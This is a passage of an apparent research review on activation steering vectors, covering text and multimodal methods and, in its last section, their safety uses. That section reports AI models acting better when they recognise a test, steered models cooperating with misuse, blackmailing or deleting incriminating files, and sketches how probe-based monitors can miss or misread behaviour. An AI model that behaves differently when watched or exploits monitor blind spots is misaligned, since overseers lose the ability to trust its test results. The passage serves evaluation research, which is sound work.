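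As an invented example with two entries, suppose the first represents the concept and the second a topic that is too common in the target examples, so that δ = (2, 2). Let S_t = ((5, 4), (4, 8)), and let the average for the other concepts be ((1, 0), (0, 14)), because they vary a lot in topic. With r = 1,

A = ((4, 4), (4, −6))

The leading eigenvector is (0.94, 0.33), and projecting δ onto it gives (2.4, 0.8). The topic and concept parts were equal before the projection, and now the topic part is a third as large as the concept part. With r = 5, the result is (2.1, 0.1).

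The table shows the results on Gemma 2 9B. AxBench scores go up to 2 and the others up to 100.

| Method | Truthfulness | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Contrastive projection | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Short prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |

The projected vector beat all six other steering methods on every test, on this model and on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Its AxBench scores were 75–151% higher than those of the difference of means. The researchers tuned the method's two extra settings, k and r, for each concept. With fixed values (k = 32 and r = 1), it still stayed ahead in 10 of 12 comparisons. When 23 people rated 296 of the responses, they ranked the methods in the same order as the judge model did.

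The projection also made steering last longer. In the 20-turn conversations, the share of acceptable replies fell from 36% to 10% with the ordinary difference of means, but only from 93% to 80% with the projected vector. This result and the projected vector's recovery from the planted topic are good evidence that confounds were making the ordinary vectors less effective.

The method works only if the unwanted variation also appears in the other concepts. It would not remove a topic that occurs only in the target examples, and its objective increases with variation within the target group, whether or not that variation relates to the concept. If the other concepts are too similar to the target, the projection can remove part of the target. In a test that varied the number of other concepts, using 5–10 gave most of the benefit, and 50 did slightly worse than 20. Applying the method to a behaviour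 like myopic reward would first require collecting examples of several other behaviours, with enough of each to estimate S_c.

### Steering in a larger, non-linear space

A difference of means can't detect how two sets of activations differ if their averages are the same. If the activations for the positive examples are −3 and 3 and those for the negative examples are −1 and 1, both means are zero, and so is the steering vector.

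Pham and colleagues multiply each activation by a large random matrix, which usually gives 8,192 numbers, and shrink the negative ones by a fixed factor. They compute and add the difference of means in this larger space, then undo the shrinking and the multiplication. They prove that the shrinking can turn a difference in spread into a difference of means.

However, a difference that separates two groups may not steer in the right direction. Suppose the larger space consists of x and −x, with negative numbers halved. The positive examples, at 3 and −3, then have a mean of (0.75, 0.75), and the negative examples, at 1 and −1, have a mean of (0.25, 0.25), so the steering vector is (0.5, 0.5). The negative example at x = 1 becomes (1, −0.5), and adding the vector gives (1.5, 0). Undoing the halving leaves 1.5 as the value of x and 0 as the value of −x. The best compromise is x = 0.75, so the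 point has moved away from the positive example at 3. Any gains in practice therefore don't prove that the method is using differences in spread.

The tests on Gemma 2 9B used 50 multiple-choice questions for each of six behaviours. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour.

| | No steering | Difference of means | Larger space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector added | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
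| Vector subtracted | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

With the vector added, the new method was ahead by 0.01 to 0.05 on five behaviours but behind by 0.15 on myopic reward. It was better at suppressing all six. The test used only two strengths in each direction, and the same strength can mean a larger push in one space than in the other, so some of this advantage may come from the larger push.

The gains in truthfulness were small. Compared with another mean-based method, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 40.6 to 42.7 on Gemma 2 2B, and from 37.1 to 39.1 on Llama 3 8B. There were only about 40 test questions, so each answer counts for 2.5 percentage points on either measure. On Gemma, the share of truthful answers was lower than without steering, and the combined score rose because the answers were more informative.

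Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs extra computation and memory. For Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 entries, the two matrix multiplications take about 59 million operations per token. This adds under 1% to the model's total computation if the method is applied at one layer, but about a quarter if it is applied at all 42.

### Choosing a direction for each input

If a behaviour has several directions, a method could choose between them as the model runs. Researchers have tried this in models that also see images, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, do it for text. Like Li and colleagues, they steer selected attention heads. Their method has three steps:

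1. At each head, sort the positive activations into between two and six clusters, and the negative activations into the same number.
2. Pair each negative cluster with a positive one, using the pairing whose differences point in the most similar directions. With six clusters there are 720 possible pairings.
3. While the model runs, steer with the difference that is most closely aligned with the current activation. A variant uses the difference that belongs to the nearest cluster.

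They tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on TruthfulQA. The table averages the score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.60 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 0.66 |
| One direction per attention head, as in Li and colleagues | 0.66 |
| Spectral editing, which projects activations | 0.71 |
| IDEEA, most closely aligned direction | 0.75 |

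The fairest test of using several directions is to compare IDEEA with the method of Li and colleagues, which steers the same kind of heads with one direction each. IDEEA scored higher on four of the six models. On Llama 2 7B, much of the difference came from refusals such as "I have no comment", which count as truthful but uninformative. These refusals made up 31% of answers with one direction and 8% with several.

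IDEEA raised scores by an average of 34% relative to the unsteered models, twice as much as spectral editing. But this average depends heavily on Gemma 2 2B, whose score doubled from 0.28 to 0.57 with IDEEA. On the other five models, the average gains were 20% for IDEEA and 21% for spectral editing.

The method assumes that the clusters are different forms of the behaviour. But it groups the activations rather than the differences within contrast pairs, so the clusters could just as well be topics or writing styles, and a comparison with random groups is needed here too. Splitting the data also increases sampling error, because with six equal clusters each mean comes from a sixth of the examples. Results got worse on all six models when each input could combine any positive cluster with any negative one.

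### Where prompting still does better

Prompting has the clearest advantage in making a model write about a particular concept. It scored highest in the original AxBench, still beat the contrastive projection there on all three models, and beat the dictionary entries that Jørgensen and Hansen selected. On personality, emotion and truthfulness, the projected vector did better than a prompt on all three models, but the prompt was a short instruction.

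Which method does better can depend on how the prompt is worded. One example is a test of IDEEA on the dictator game, in which Llama 3 8B chose how to split money between itself and a stranger. The researchers scored how strongly the choices reflected four traits, such as self-interest and aversion to unequal outcomes. The results are averaged over the four traits.

| Method | Average trait score |
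|---|---|
| No steering | 0.25 |
| One direction per attention head | 0.51 |
| Prompt that names the trait | 0.53 |
| IDEEA, nearest cluster | 0.55 |
| Prompt that also describes how such a person decides | 0.73 |

In this test, the detailed prompt worked much better than any vector. Wang, Li and colleagues treat it as an artificial upper bound because it reveals the criteria for the decision, but anyone who wants the behaviour can write such a prompt.

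## Does averaging work in models that also see images?

An averaged vector can work in a multimodal model when its examples all require the same change, such as refusing, and it can even be built from text alone. It does little or nothing when the positive examples are correct answers, because the correct answer differs from image to image.

### From image to tokens

*Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2025) describes the design that most multimodal models share. A vision encoder, a network trained on images, turns the picture into a list of vectors. A connector converts these into image tokens, which are vectors of the same length as the language model's token vectors. The language model then processes the image tokens, the question and the answer so far as a single sequence.

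Each image token has its own residual stream, so researchers can add a steering vector to it as they would to a word. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed this with a plain yellow-orange image. They took the direction for "red" from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a text-only model, and added it to the image tokens of PaliGemma 2 10B, a multimodal model built on Gemma. As they increased the strength, the model's top colour word changed to orange and then, above a strength of 75, to red.

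Researchers have to decide whether to steer the image tokens, the text tokens or both. In many models, a token can affect only later tokens. The image tokens come before the question, so steering them can affect everything that follows, while steering the question leaves them unchanged. Researchers can also build contrast pairs in more ways than with text-only models: from text alone, from an intact and a damaged copy of an image, or from one image followed by two different answers.

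### Vectors from the text-only model

Gan and colleagues needed no images to build their vectors. They collected sentences that each contained a word for a visual concept, such as a spatial relation or a number. In the text-only model underneath each multimodal one, they computed

v = mean activation at the concept words − mean activation at other words in the same sentences

The experiments tested the vectors on CV-Bench, a set of questions about images, using 500–600 questions per task to choose the layer and steering strength and another 150 to measure accuracy. The table shows the change in accuracy, averaged over three models (PaliGemma 2 3B and 10B, and Idefics3 8B).

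| Steered tokens | Spatial relations | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Text | +6.0 points | +0.7 |
| Image | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Both | +5.6 | +1.3 |

The largest gains were 7.3 points on spatial relations (for example, from 76.0% to 83.3% on PaliGemma 2 3B) and 3.3 points on counting. According to the paper's abstract, both gains came from the difference of means, but the detailed results show that the counting gain came from a sparse-autoencoder vector. The difference of means improved counting by at most 2.7 points, or four questions out of 150.

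Prompting hardly helped. When Gan and colleagues used the best of 30 prompts for each task, accuracy on spatial relations changed by between −2 and +2 points. This is the reverse of the AxBench result, where prompting easily outperformed steering. A prompt can tell a model what to write about but may not help if the model misreads the picture.

The vectors also worked on five other datasets without a new search for the layer and strength. The difference of means raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.0 for prompting. Much of this gain came from CLEVR, a counting test on which Idefics3 went from 59.8% to 94.0%. Without CLEVR, the average gain is about 4.5 points. All three kinds of vector raised Idefics3's CLEVR score by at least 24 points, so the gain may have more to do with how Idefics3 handles CLEVR than with the concept of number. The main comparisons don't include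 random vectors, and a vector for object attributes also improved answers about spatial relations, so it is unclear how much a vector's effect depends on the concept it was built for.

### Refusing and deferring to an expert

A single average can mix changes that should stay separate. Parekh and colleagues steered LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, on 1,531 queries from a safety benchmark. The text of each query is harmless, and the image supplies the dangerous part, for instance as words printed at the bottom. The model should decline to help in nine of the twelve categories and recommend a human expert in the other three (legal, financial and health questions), where a flat refusal would be unhelpful.

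They appended two opposed completions to each query and subtracted the activations at the last token. For the nine harmful categories, one completion treated the request as harmful and the other as safe. For the advice categories, one left the question to a professional and the other to an AI. Averaging over all queries mixes the two contrasts, much as Anderson and colleagues mixed examples of different behaviours.

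Each query's own difference avoids the mixture, but nobody knows in advance which completions suit a new query. So they trained a small network to predict the difference:

1. For each training query, record the activation h at its last token (layer 30) and the query's own steering vector z (layer 15).
2. Train a two-layer network g to minimise the average of |z − g(h)|².
3. For a new query, compute h and add αg(h) at layer 15 to every token of the answer.

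The function with the smallest squared error returns the average of z over all queries that share the same h. The network therefore still averages, but over similar queries instead of all of them.

The table shows results on the held-out fifth of the queries. The harm score is the share of responses that a safety classifier rated unsafe, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 upwards.

| Steering vector | Harm score | Refers to an expert | Quality (0–9) |
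|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0.250 | 6.92 |
| Random | 0.183 | 0.224 | 6.36 |
| Average, both kinds of completion | 0.161 | 0.329 | 6.61 |
| Average, refusal completions only | 0.089 | 0.276 | 6.42 |
| Predicted for each query | 0.082 | 0.395 | 6.56 |

The refusal-only average reduced harm almost as much as the predicted vectors did, so one direction is nearly enough if the only goal is refusal. Mixing in the other contrast improved deferral but nearly doubled the harm score. The random vector reduced harm about four fifths as much as the mixed average did, so much of the mixed average's reduction may come from simply disturbing the model. The evidence on deferral is thin. The scores are consistent with a test set of 76 advice queries, which would mean the predicted vectors beat the mixed average by five responses.

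### When correct answers cancel out

Parekh and colleagues also tried to reduce hallucination, which here means describing objects that aren't in the image. They used POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in the image and where the correct answer is "yes" for half the questions. Each contrast pair showed the same image and question twice, once with the correct answer and once with the incorrect one. The table shows average accuracy over POPE's three subsets.

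| Steering vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.5% |
| Random | 78.3% |
| Average | 79.4% |
| Predicted for each question | 83.6% |
| Each question's own difference | 87.2% |

They attribute the failure of the average to the variety of objects in the questions. The yes-or-no format offers a simpler reason. Let y be the activation for "yes" minus the activation for "no", and let t be whatever correct answers have in common. The differences are then

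t + y, when the correct answer is "yes"

t − y, when the correct answer is "no"

With equal numbers of each, y cancels and the average is t. Balancing the answer letters in text pairs is useful because it has the same effect. But on POPE, the answer accounts for most of the contrast, and t may be very small.

The individual differences keep y, but that makes their success hard to interpret. A question's own vector contains the correct answer, so adding it amounts to giving the model the answer. The network trained on 70% of the questions with their correct answers, so it may partly have learned to answer such questions.

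### Cluster-specific directions

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MAST*, also found that an average of correct-minus-incorrect differences doesn't help. They used all four CV-Bench tasks, with 128 training questions for each. Their alternative, MAST, chooses directions separately for every question:

1. Within each task, sort the training questions into five clusters according to the activation at the end of the prompt, before any answer.
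2. In each cluster, find the medoid, which is the example closest to the rest. Store its activation and its answer difference, partly smoothed towards the other differences in the cluster.
3. For a new question, find the three medoids with the most similar activations and add a weighted average of their directions.

The table shows accuracy on LLaVA 1.5 7B.

| Steering vector | Relation | Count | Distance | Depth | Average |
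|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 47.5% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 50.9% |
| Random | 59.4% | 49.5% | 27.1% | 73.3% | 52.3% |
| Global mean | 56.2% | 46.7% | 22.9% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| Cluster-specific | 79.0% | 53.8% | 39.6% | 99.6% | 68.0% |

On Qwen2-VL 7B, a stronger model, the global mean left the average at 77.4% and MAST raised it to 80.8%. The comparison favours MAST somewhat, because Chen and colleagues chose the layer by comparing MAST's gains across layers and tuned only the strength of the global mean. This advantage seems unlikely to explain an 18-point gap on LLaVA.

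Their explanation is that the clusters' directions conflict, so the average is close to none of them. The five directions for the distance task have an average cosine similarity of only 0.03 with each other. If k directions have equal lengths and an average pairwise cosine of c, the length of their mean, as a fraction of one direction's length, is

√((1 + (k − 1)c) / k)

The average cosine between the mean and the individual directions is the same number. For k = 5 and c = 0.03, it is √(1.12/5) = 0.47. The table compares cosines calculated this way with the ones Chen and colleagues measured.

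| Task | Average cosine between clusters | Calculated cosine with the mean | Measured cosine with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Depth | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Relation | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Count | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The measured values are a little lower, perhaps because real clusters differ in size and their directions differ in length. The geometric claim is roughly right, but it doesn't explain why the average fails completely. A cosine of 0.47 is about what Braun and colleagues found between individual text examples and the vector for their most steerable behaviours. Adding the mean once would move an activation 22% of the way along its own cluster's direction. Adding it at 4.5 times the strength would move the activation the whole way, but also 1.9 times as far perpendicular to that direction. Chen and colleagues tried strengths up to 5 and still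 found no benefit.

The low cosines also don't prove that there are separate clusters. Each medoid is a single example, and single examples can have low cosines with each other even when they share a direction. In Braun's hardest text behaviours, a directional agreement of 0.19 implies a cosine of about 0.04 between separate pairs.

More worryingly, the cluster directions may encode answers. A medoid's direction points from a wrong answer towards a right one, so it may push a new question towards the answer that was right for the medoid. With 64 clusters per task, or about two examples in each, steering raised validation accuracy on spatial relations from 55% to 100%. With so few examples per cluster, the method comes close to looking up similar training questions and copying their answers.

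Chen and colleagues also tried a contrast without answers, between an instruction to use the image and an instruction to ignore it. With the same clustering method, accuracy fell from 47.3% to 22.0%. This suggests that MAST depends on the answers in its examples, though they caution that they tested only one pair of instructions.

### Why the two CV-Bench studies disagree

Gan and colleagues found that a difference of means helps on CV-Bench. Chen and colleagues found that it doesn't, but the two groups' experiments differ in nearly every respect.

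| | Gan and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | PaliGemma 2, Idefics3 | LLaVA 1.5, Qwen2-VL |
| Examples | Sentences without images | Image questions with answers |
| Contrast | Concept words minus other words | Correct answer minus incorrect answer |
| Vectors | One for each concept | One for all four tasks |
| Tuning | Layer and strength for each task | One layer per model, strength tuned |
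| Steered tokens | Prompt only | Prompt and answer |
| Test questions | 150 per task | 2,110 in total |

The most important difference is probably which examples are contrasted. Gan and colleagues' positive examples for spatial relations are all words about spatial relations, so what they share remains after averaging. When the positive examples are correct answers, the answer may be "A" for one image and "B" for the next, so much of the difference cancels. The models may also matter, and running both constructions on the same model would show how much.

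Gan and colleagues built a separate vector for each concept, so their weak counting results must have a cause other than the use of a global mean. Chen and colleagues, however, interpret the small gains outside spatial relations as evidence that a global mean can't serve different tasks.

### Fewer hallucinations or shorter captions?

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) introduced VTI, which later studies often use as a baseline. VTI uses 50 examples to steer both the language model and the vision encoder. For the language model, they paired accurate captions with versions that a GPT model had rewritten to include hallucinations, and subtracted the activations at the last token. For the encoder, they hid random patches in several copies of an image, averaged the encoder's activations over them, and subtracted the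 activations for the intact image. They had found that adding slight noise to an image greatly changed about 15% of the encoder's features, and that averaging over noisy copies reduced hallucination.

In both cases they kept the first principal component of the differences instead of the mean. The result is still one fixed vector for all images. It raised accuracy on POPE from 79.8% to 86.5% on LLaVA 1.5, and from 83.5% to 85.2% on Qwen-VL. The text pairs don't have the cancellation problem, because every pair contrasts an accurate caption with an inaccurate one.

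Results on written captions are harder to interpret. The usual measure, CHAIR, includes the share of captions that mention at least one absent object, and this share tends to be lower for short captions because they name fewer objects. For example, if each object named has a 10% chance of being absent from the image, a caption that names eight objects has a 57% chance of containing an error, and one that names four has a 34% chance.

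Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* that VTI shortens captions, and more so at higher strengths. They ran the steered and unsteered models on identical text and compared the logit of the end-of-text marker with that of the best alternative. VTI narrowed the gap throughout, so the model was more likely to stop early. Another steering method, Nullu, kept captions long but shifted the model towards rarer words.

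Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to random damage to the image, which changes more than the tendency to hallucinate. These extra changes are confounds, as length and word choice are in text. The team instead trains a small network to alter the image tokens so that hallucination becomes more likely while most other predictions stay the same, and builds the steering direction from that contrast.

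VTI can also damage a model's other abilities. *Revis* (2026) reports that VTI reduced the share of captions with hallucinated objects from 14% to 9%, but lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual abilities, from 70.2 to 56.4.

Choosing between several vectors may reduce hallucination further. In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted questions into four clusters by meaning and built a truthfulness vector for each. For a new question, they used the vector of the most similar cluster and a fixed vector for visual perception. On LLaVA 1.5, the share of captions with hallucinated objects fell from 51.0% to 30.8%, compared with 35.8% for VTI. When they combined the four truthfulness vectors into one, the gains on a separate question-answering benchmark were smaller, and Qwen-VL did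 worse on questions about position than it did without steering.

The CHAIR scores alone don't show whether these captions also became shorter. Parekh and colleagues did report caption length for their predicted vectors, and it barely changed (79.6 to 78.8). Both their CHAIR measures improved by only about one point. They capped captions at 128 tokens, while Yin and colleagues allowed 512, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

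### Carrying refusal from text to images

Models often refuse a harmful request when it is written as text but comply when the harmful part is in an image. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot test in which 98.3% of responses were safe when the danger was in the text and 53.3% when it was in the image. In 37% of 200 failures examined on Qwen3-VL 8B, the response ignored the dangerous part of the image. In the other 63%, it addressed that part, for instance by naming a firearm, but didn't treat it as a risk.

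D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a refusal direction computed from text could help models refuse unsafe images. They subtracted the mean activation for ordinary prompts that the model accepted from the mean for harmful prompts that it refused. Strengthening each activation's component along this direction made models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones at most layers. But the models also refused many safe images, up to 96.4% at one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

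The cause was a shift common to all images. Activations for safe and unsafe images both lay towards the refusal side, so steering pushed both further that way. D'Incà and colleagues estimated the shift from randomly coloured images, which have no content to refuse, and subtracted it. This resembles mean-centring, applied to the input instead of the steering vector. Let c be the corrected activation and d the refusal direction with length 1. Their method then works like a switch:

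- If c · d is positive, add r · d.
- Otherwise, add nothing.

Here r is the distance from c to the nearer of the two text averages, so the strength needs no tuning. Text examples also determine the layer. The table shows how often models refused to caption images and how their accuracy changed on MMMU, a test of knowledge and visual reasoning.

| Model | Unsafe images, no steering | Unsafe images, steered | Safe images, steered | Change on MMMU |
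|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% | 0.0 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% | −12.6 |

Without steering, the models refused at most 0.5% of safe images. The correction matters a great deal for some models. Steered without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images. Qwen3.5 lost a quarter of its MMMU score, though D'Incà and colleagues describe this side effect as modest. The same text directions also increased refusals of harmful video requests, from 28.8% to 88.2% on Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% on InternVL3.5.

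Xiao and colleagues took the mean activation for harmful text requests that the model refused and subtracted the mean for risky image requests that it wrongly answered. Of the resulting directions, they chose the one that increased refusal most on risky inputs relative to harmless ones. It came from a layer just before those that most directly triggered refusals. They then used gradient descent to reduce the direction's effect on harmless inputs while preserving its effect on risky ones.

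| Model and direction | Unsafe responses, VLSBench | Unsafe responses, SIUO | General ability (MME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, no steering | 34.1% | 46.7% | 2,390 |
| Averaged direction | 3.9% | 25.1% | 2,371 |
| Refined direction | 1.5% | 19.8% | 2,389 |
| Gemma 3 12B, no steering | 69.4% | 68.9% | 2,111 |
| Averaged direction | 1.3% | 11.4% | 2,002 |
| Refined direction | 3.0% | 23.4% | 2,084 |

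The plain average produced most of the improvement. Refining it improved both safety and general ability for Qwen, but for Gemma it recovered general ability and lost some safety. The risky training examples came from VLSBench, so SIUO is the fairer test. On SIUO, the share of Qwen3-VL 8B's responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so the refined vector did more than make the model refuse. Xiao and colleagues also report almost no loss on MM-Vet, but they had used 217 MM-Vet questions as their harmless training examples.

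## What are these vectors used for in AI safety, and how much does their noise matter there?

Researchers use steering vectors to monitor models, test them before release, look for the causes of bad behaviour and, more rarely, control deployed models. An imprecise vector can still help researchers find things that deserve a closer look, but it is weak evidence about what caused a behaviour and a poor choice as the only safeguard.

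### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a difference of means for a character trait, such as sycophancy. A team at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a written description of the trait, which an automated pipeline uses to produce the contrasting examples. Researchers later built ten such vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality trait, and combined them to control several traits at once.

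Subtracting a persona vector can suppress a trait that fine-tuning accidentally introduced. The vector can also serve as a warning signal, because an activation's position along it indicates how strongly the trait is present. Measuring this doesn't change the model's behaviour.

Sampling error does little harm when a steering vector is used to detect a trait. Suppose activations vary equally in every direction, apart from the shift that the trait causes. If the vector has a cosine of c with the trait's true direction, it separates activations with and without the trait c times as well as a perfect vector would, measured by d′. With 50 contrast pairs and 15 times as much noise as signal in each pair (in squared length), c is about 0.88. If a perfect vector had a d′ of 3, the estimated vector's would be 2.6, and the accuracy of a threshold halfway between the groups would fall from 93% to 91%.

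Confounds are more dangerous for monitoring. Suppose the vector contains the direction of some topic at half the strength of the trait. If the topic moves activations twice as far as the trait does, a harmless text on that topic gives the same reading as a text that shows the trait. The monitor could also miss bad behaviour if the examples used to build the vector reflect how a model talks rather than how it acts, as happened with the vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues built from descriptions of risk-takers.

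The Anthropic team also added persona vectors during fine-tuning to prevent the model from developing the corresponding traits. If the added vector already pushes the model towards flattery, for example, training changes the weights less in that direction. The developer then removes the vector before using the model.

Here the direction needs to be more precise. In a simplified picture, the training data calls for a shift of length s along the trait's direction, and the weights learn whatever part of it the vector doesn't supply. If the vector is strong enough to supply the whole shift but is slightly off, the weights also learn to cancel its sideways error. Removing the vector leaves that correction behind, with a length of

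s × √(1 − c²) / c

At c = 0.88 this is 0.54s, so the model avoids the trait but acquires an unintended change about half the size of s. If the sideways direction doesn't affect the later layers, training doesn't push the model to cancel the error, and the problem disappears.

### Monitoring during training

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the developer's tests of the model, describes monitoring on a larger scale. Anthropic used contrast pairs to pick out sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, then measured how strongly those features activated on samples of training transcripts. It flagged transcripts where a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set.

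A language model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded those where the model being studied was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Researchers then read the most worrying ones. In one, the model being studied had no tool for deleting files and emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt and shame was active.

This procedure can tolerate a lot of noise. If one transcript in 10,000 contains a real problem, flagging the top 1% means checking about 100 transcripts for each real case. A false alarm mostly just takes time to dismiss. A problem outside the top 1% is more serious, because nobody looks at it.

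Anthropic also used a difference of means to build a probe for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The positive prompts described a situation as a test, and the negative ones described the same situation without calling it one. The probe was somewhat noisy and agreed only weakly with another tool, a language model that describes activations in words. Anthropic had more confidence in cases that both tools flagged, but both use the same model's activations, so their agreement isn't fully independent confirmation.

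The tool that uses words, combined with the model's own statements, indicated awareness in 7.6% of turns in simulated safety tests, but in only 7 of about 2,700 turns in ordinary coding sessions. False alarms at that low a rate couldn't explain the test result, although Anthropic notes that they may be more common in high-stakes conversations.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic withheld the full results of three tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, which involved blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In an explanation quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that the model had often stated it was in a test, so they didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. Researchers can investigate this problem by subtracting a steering vector for "this is a test" and checking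 whether the model behaves worse.

Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested this on a model whose deployment behavior they knew, because they had trained it to write Python code with type hints (notes on what kind of data each variable holds) during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated and made it act as if deployed. This is good evidence that the method can work, at least for a behavior that researchers have trained into a model.

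Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) applies the method to a commercial model. The researchers steered against ten sparse-autoencoder features and four difference vectors. They made each difference vector by subtracting the model's activations on one short prompt from its activations on another. One pair contrasted "The following is a fictional scenario" with the same sentence about a real scenario. The table shows the results on three sets of prompts designed to elicit misbehavior.

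| Test | Mentioned being tested, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | at most 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Steering along ten random features produced no misaligned actions on the 100 prompts, so simply disturbing the model wasn't enough to cause them. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It also stresses that the steered model did no worse than Sonnet 4. But a rate of 9% on 100 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5–16%, so the test can't reliably distinguish the two models.

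The random features had the same length as the features for evaluation awareness, but the four subtracted vectors kept their different raw lengths, so the control is less informative for those vectors.

Anthropic also considers other explanations. The vectors might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, although nothing in the prompts refers to good or bad conduct. Steering might also have weakened the model's reasoning. In one steered response, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering.

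### One pair against an average

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models, including Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it compared four vectors in simulated conversations run by another model. Two were built from Hua and colleagues' contrasting prompts and were averaged over a variety of prompts, while the other two each came from a single pair.

The only vector with a clear effect came from a single pair of prompts. The positive prompt described the assistant as "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation", and the negative prompt described it as having a conversation with a user. Steering against this vector made the model mention testing less and misbehave moderately more, mainly by cooperating with harmful requests. The averaged vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects.

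If averaging only removed noise, the averaged vectors should have worked at least as well. Perhaps the single pair happened to capture the right kind of awareness. But subtracting that pair's vector also pushes the model towards an ordinary conversation with a user, which could make it more obliging whether or not it suspects a test. That would fit the kind of misbehaviour that increased.

Anthropic offers two interpretations. One is that Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than it was in tests. The other is that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a harmful request from a real user.

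Scores for sycophancy and for helping to deceive users stayed near zero, as did the rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Accuracy on biology questions stayed about the same, so there was no sign that the model had been hiding its knowledge.

These null results are weaker evidence if the steered model still suspected a test, because that suspicion may have made it behave better. In the blackmail test, the steered model almost never mentioned being tested, but a tool that translates activations into words still found signs of awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts.

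Anthropic used three new vectors on an early version of Mythos Preview, one each for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Steering against these vectors again moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

### When unrelated vectors have the same effect

For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the "random" controls were activation differences between ordinary sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These had little effect on the Claude models. The UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on GLM-5, an open-weight model, and got a different result.

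*UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* (Smith, 2026), an AI-generated news summary, describes a control vector made from sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. This vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail. When steered towards "top shelf", the model said it was being evaluated and didn't blackmail anyone.

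Averaging results across control vectors can hide such effects, because changes in opposite directions cancel, so the relevant measure is how widely the results vary between controls.

A simple calculation shows how many controls a test needs. Suppose a researcher tries m vectors for evaluation awareness and k unrelated ones, and the two kinds don't really differ. The chance that one of the m has the largest effect is

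m / (m + k)

With four target vectors and ten controls, the probability that a target vector ranks first by chance is 29%. Reducing it to 5% takes 76 controls, or 19 with only one target vector. A large gap between the target and the controls is more convincing than the ranking alone, but a handful of controls isn't enough to estimate how large a gap could arise by chance.

Steering at many layers may make the problem worse, and Anthropic and the UK team both steered at every layer. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a steering strength of about a tenth of the length of a typical middle-layer activation. Ten such additions in similar directions could add up to the length of a whole activation.

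According to Smith, the UK team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal a real effect of evaluation awareness. The team also got promising early results from vectors that change what the model thinks a test is for, instead of hiding that it is a test.

### Results from other models

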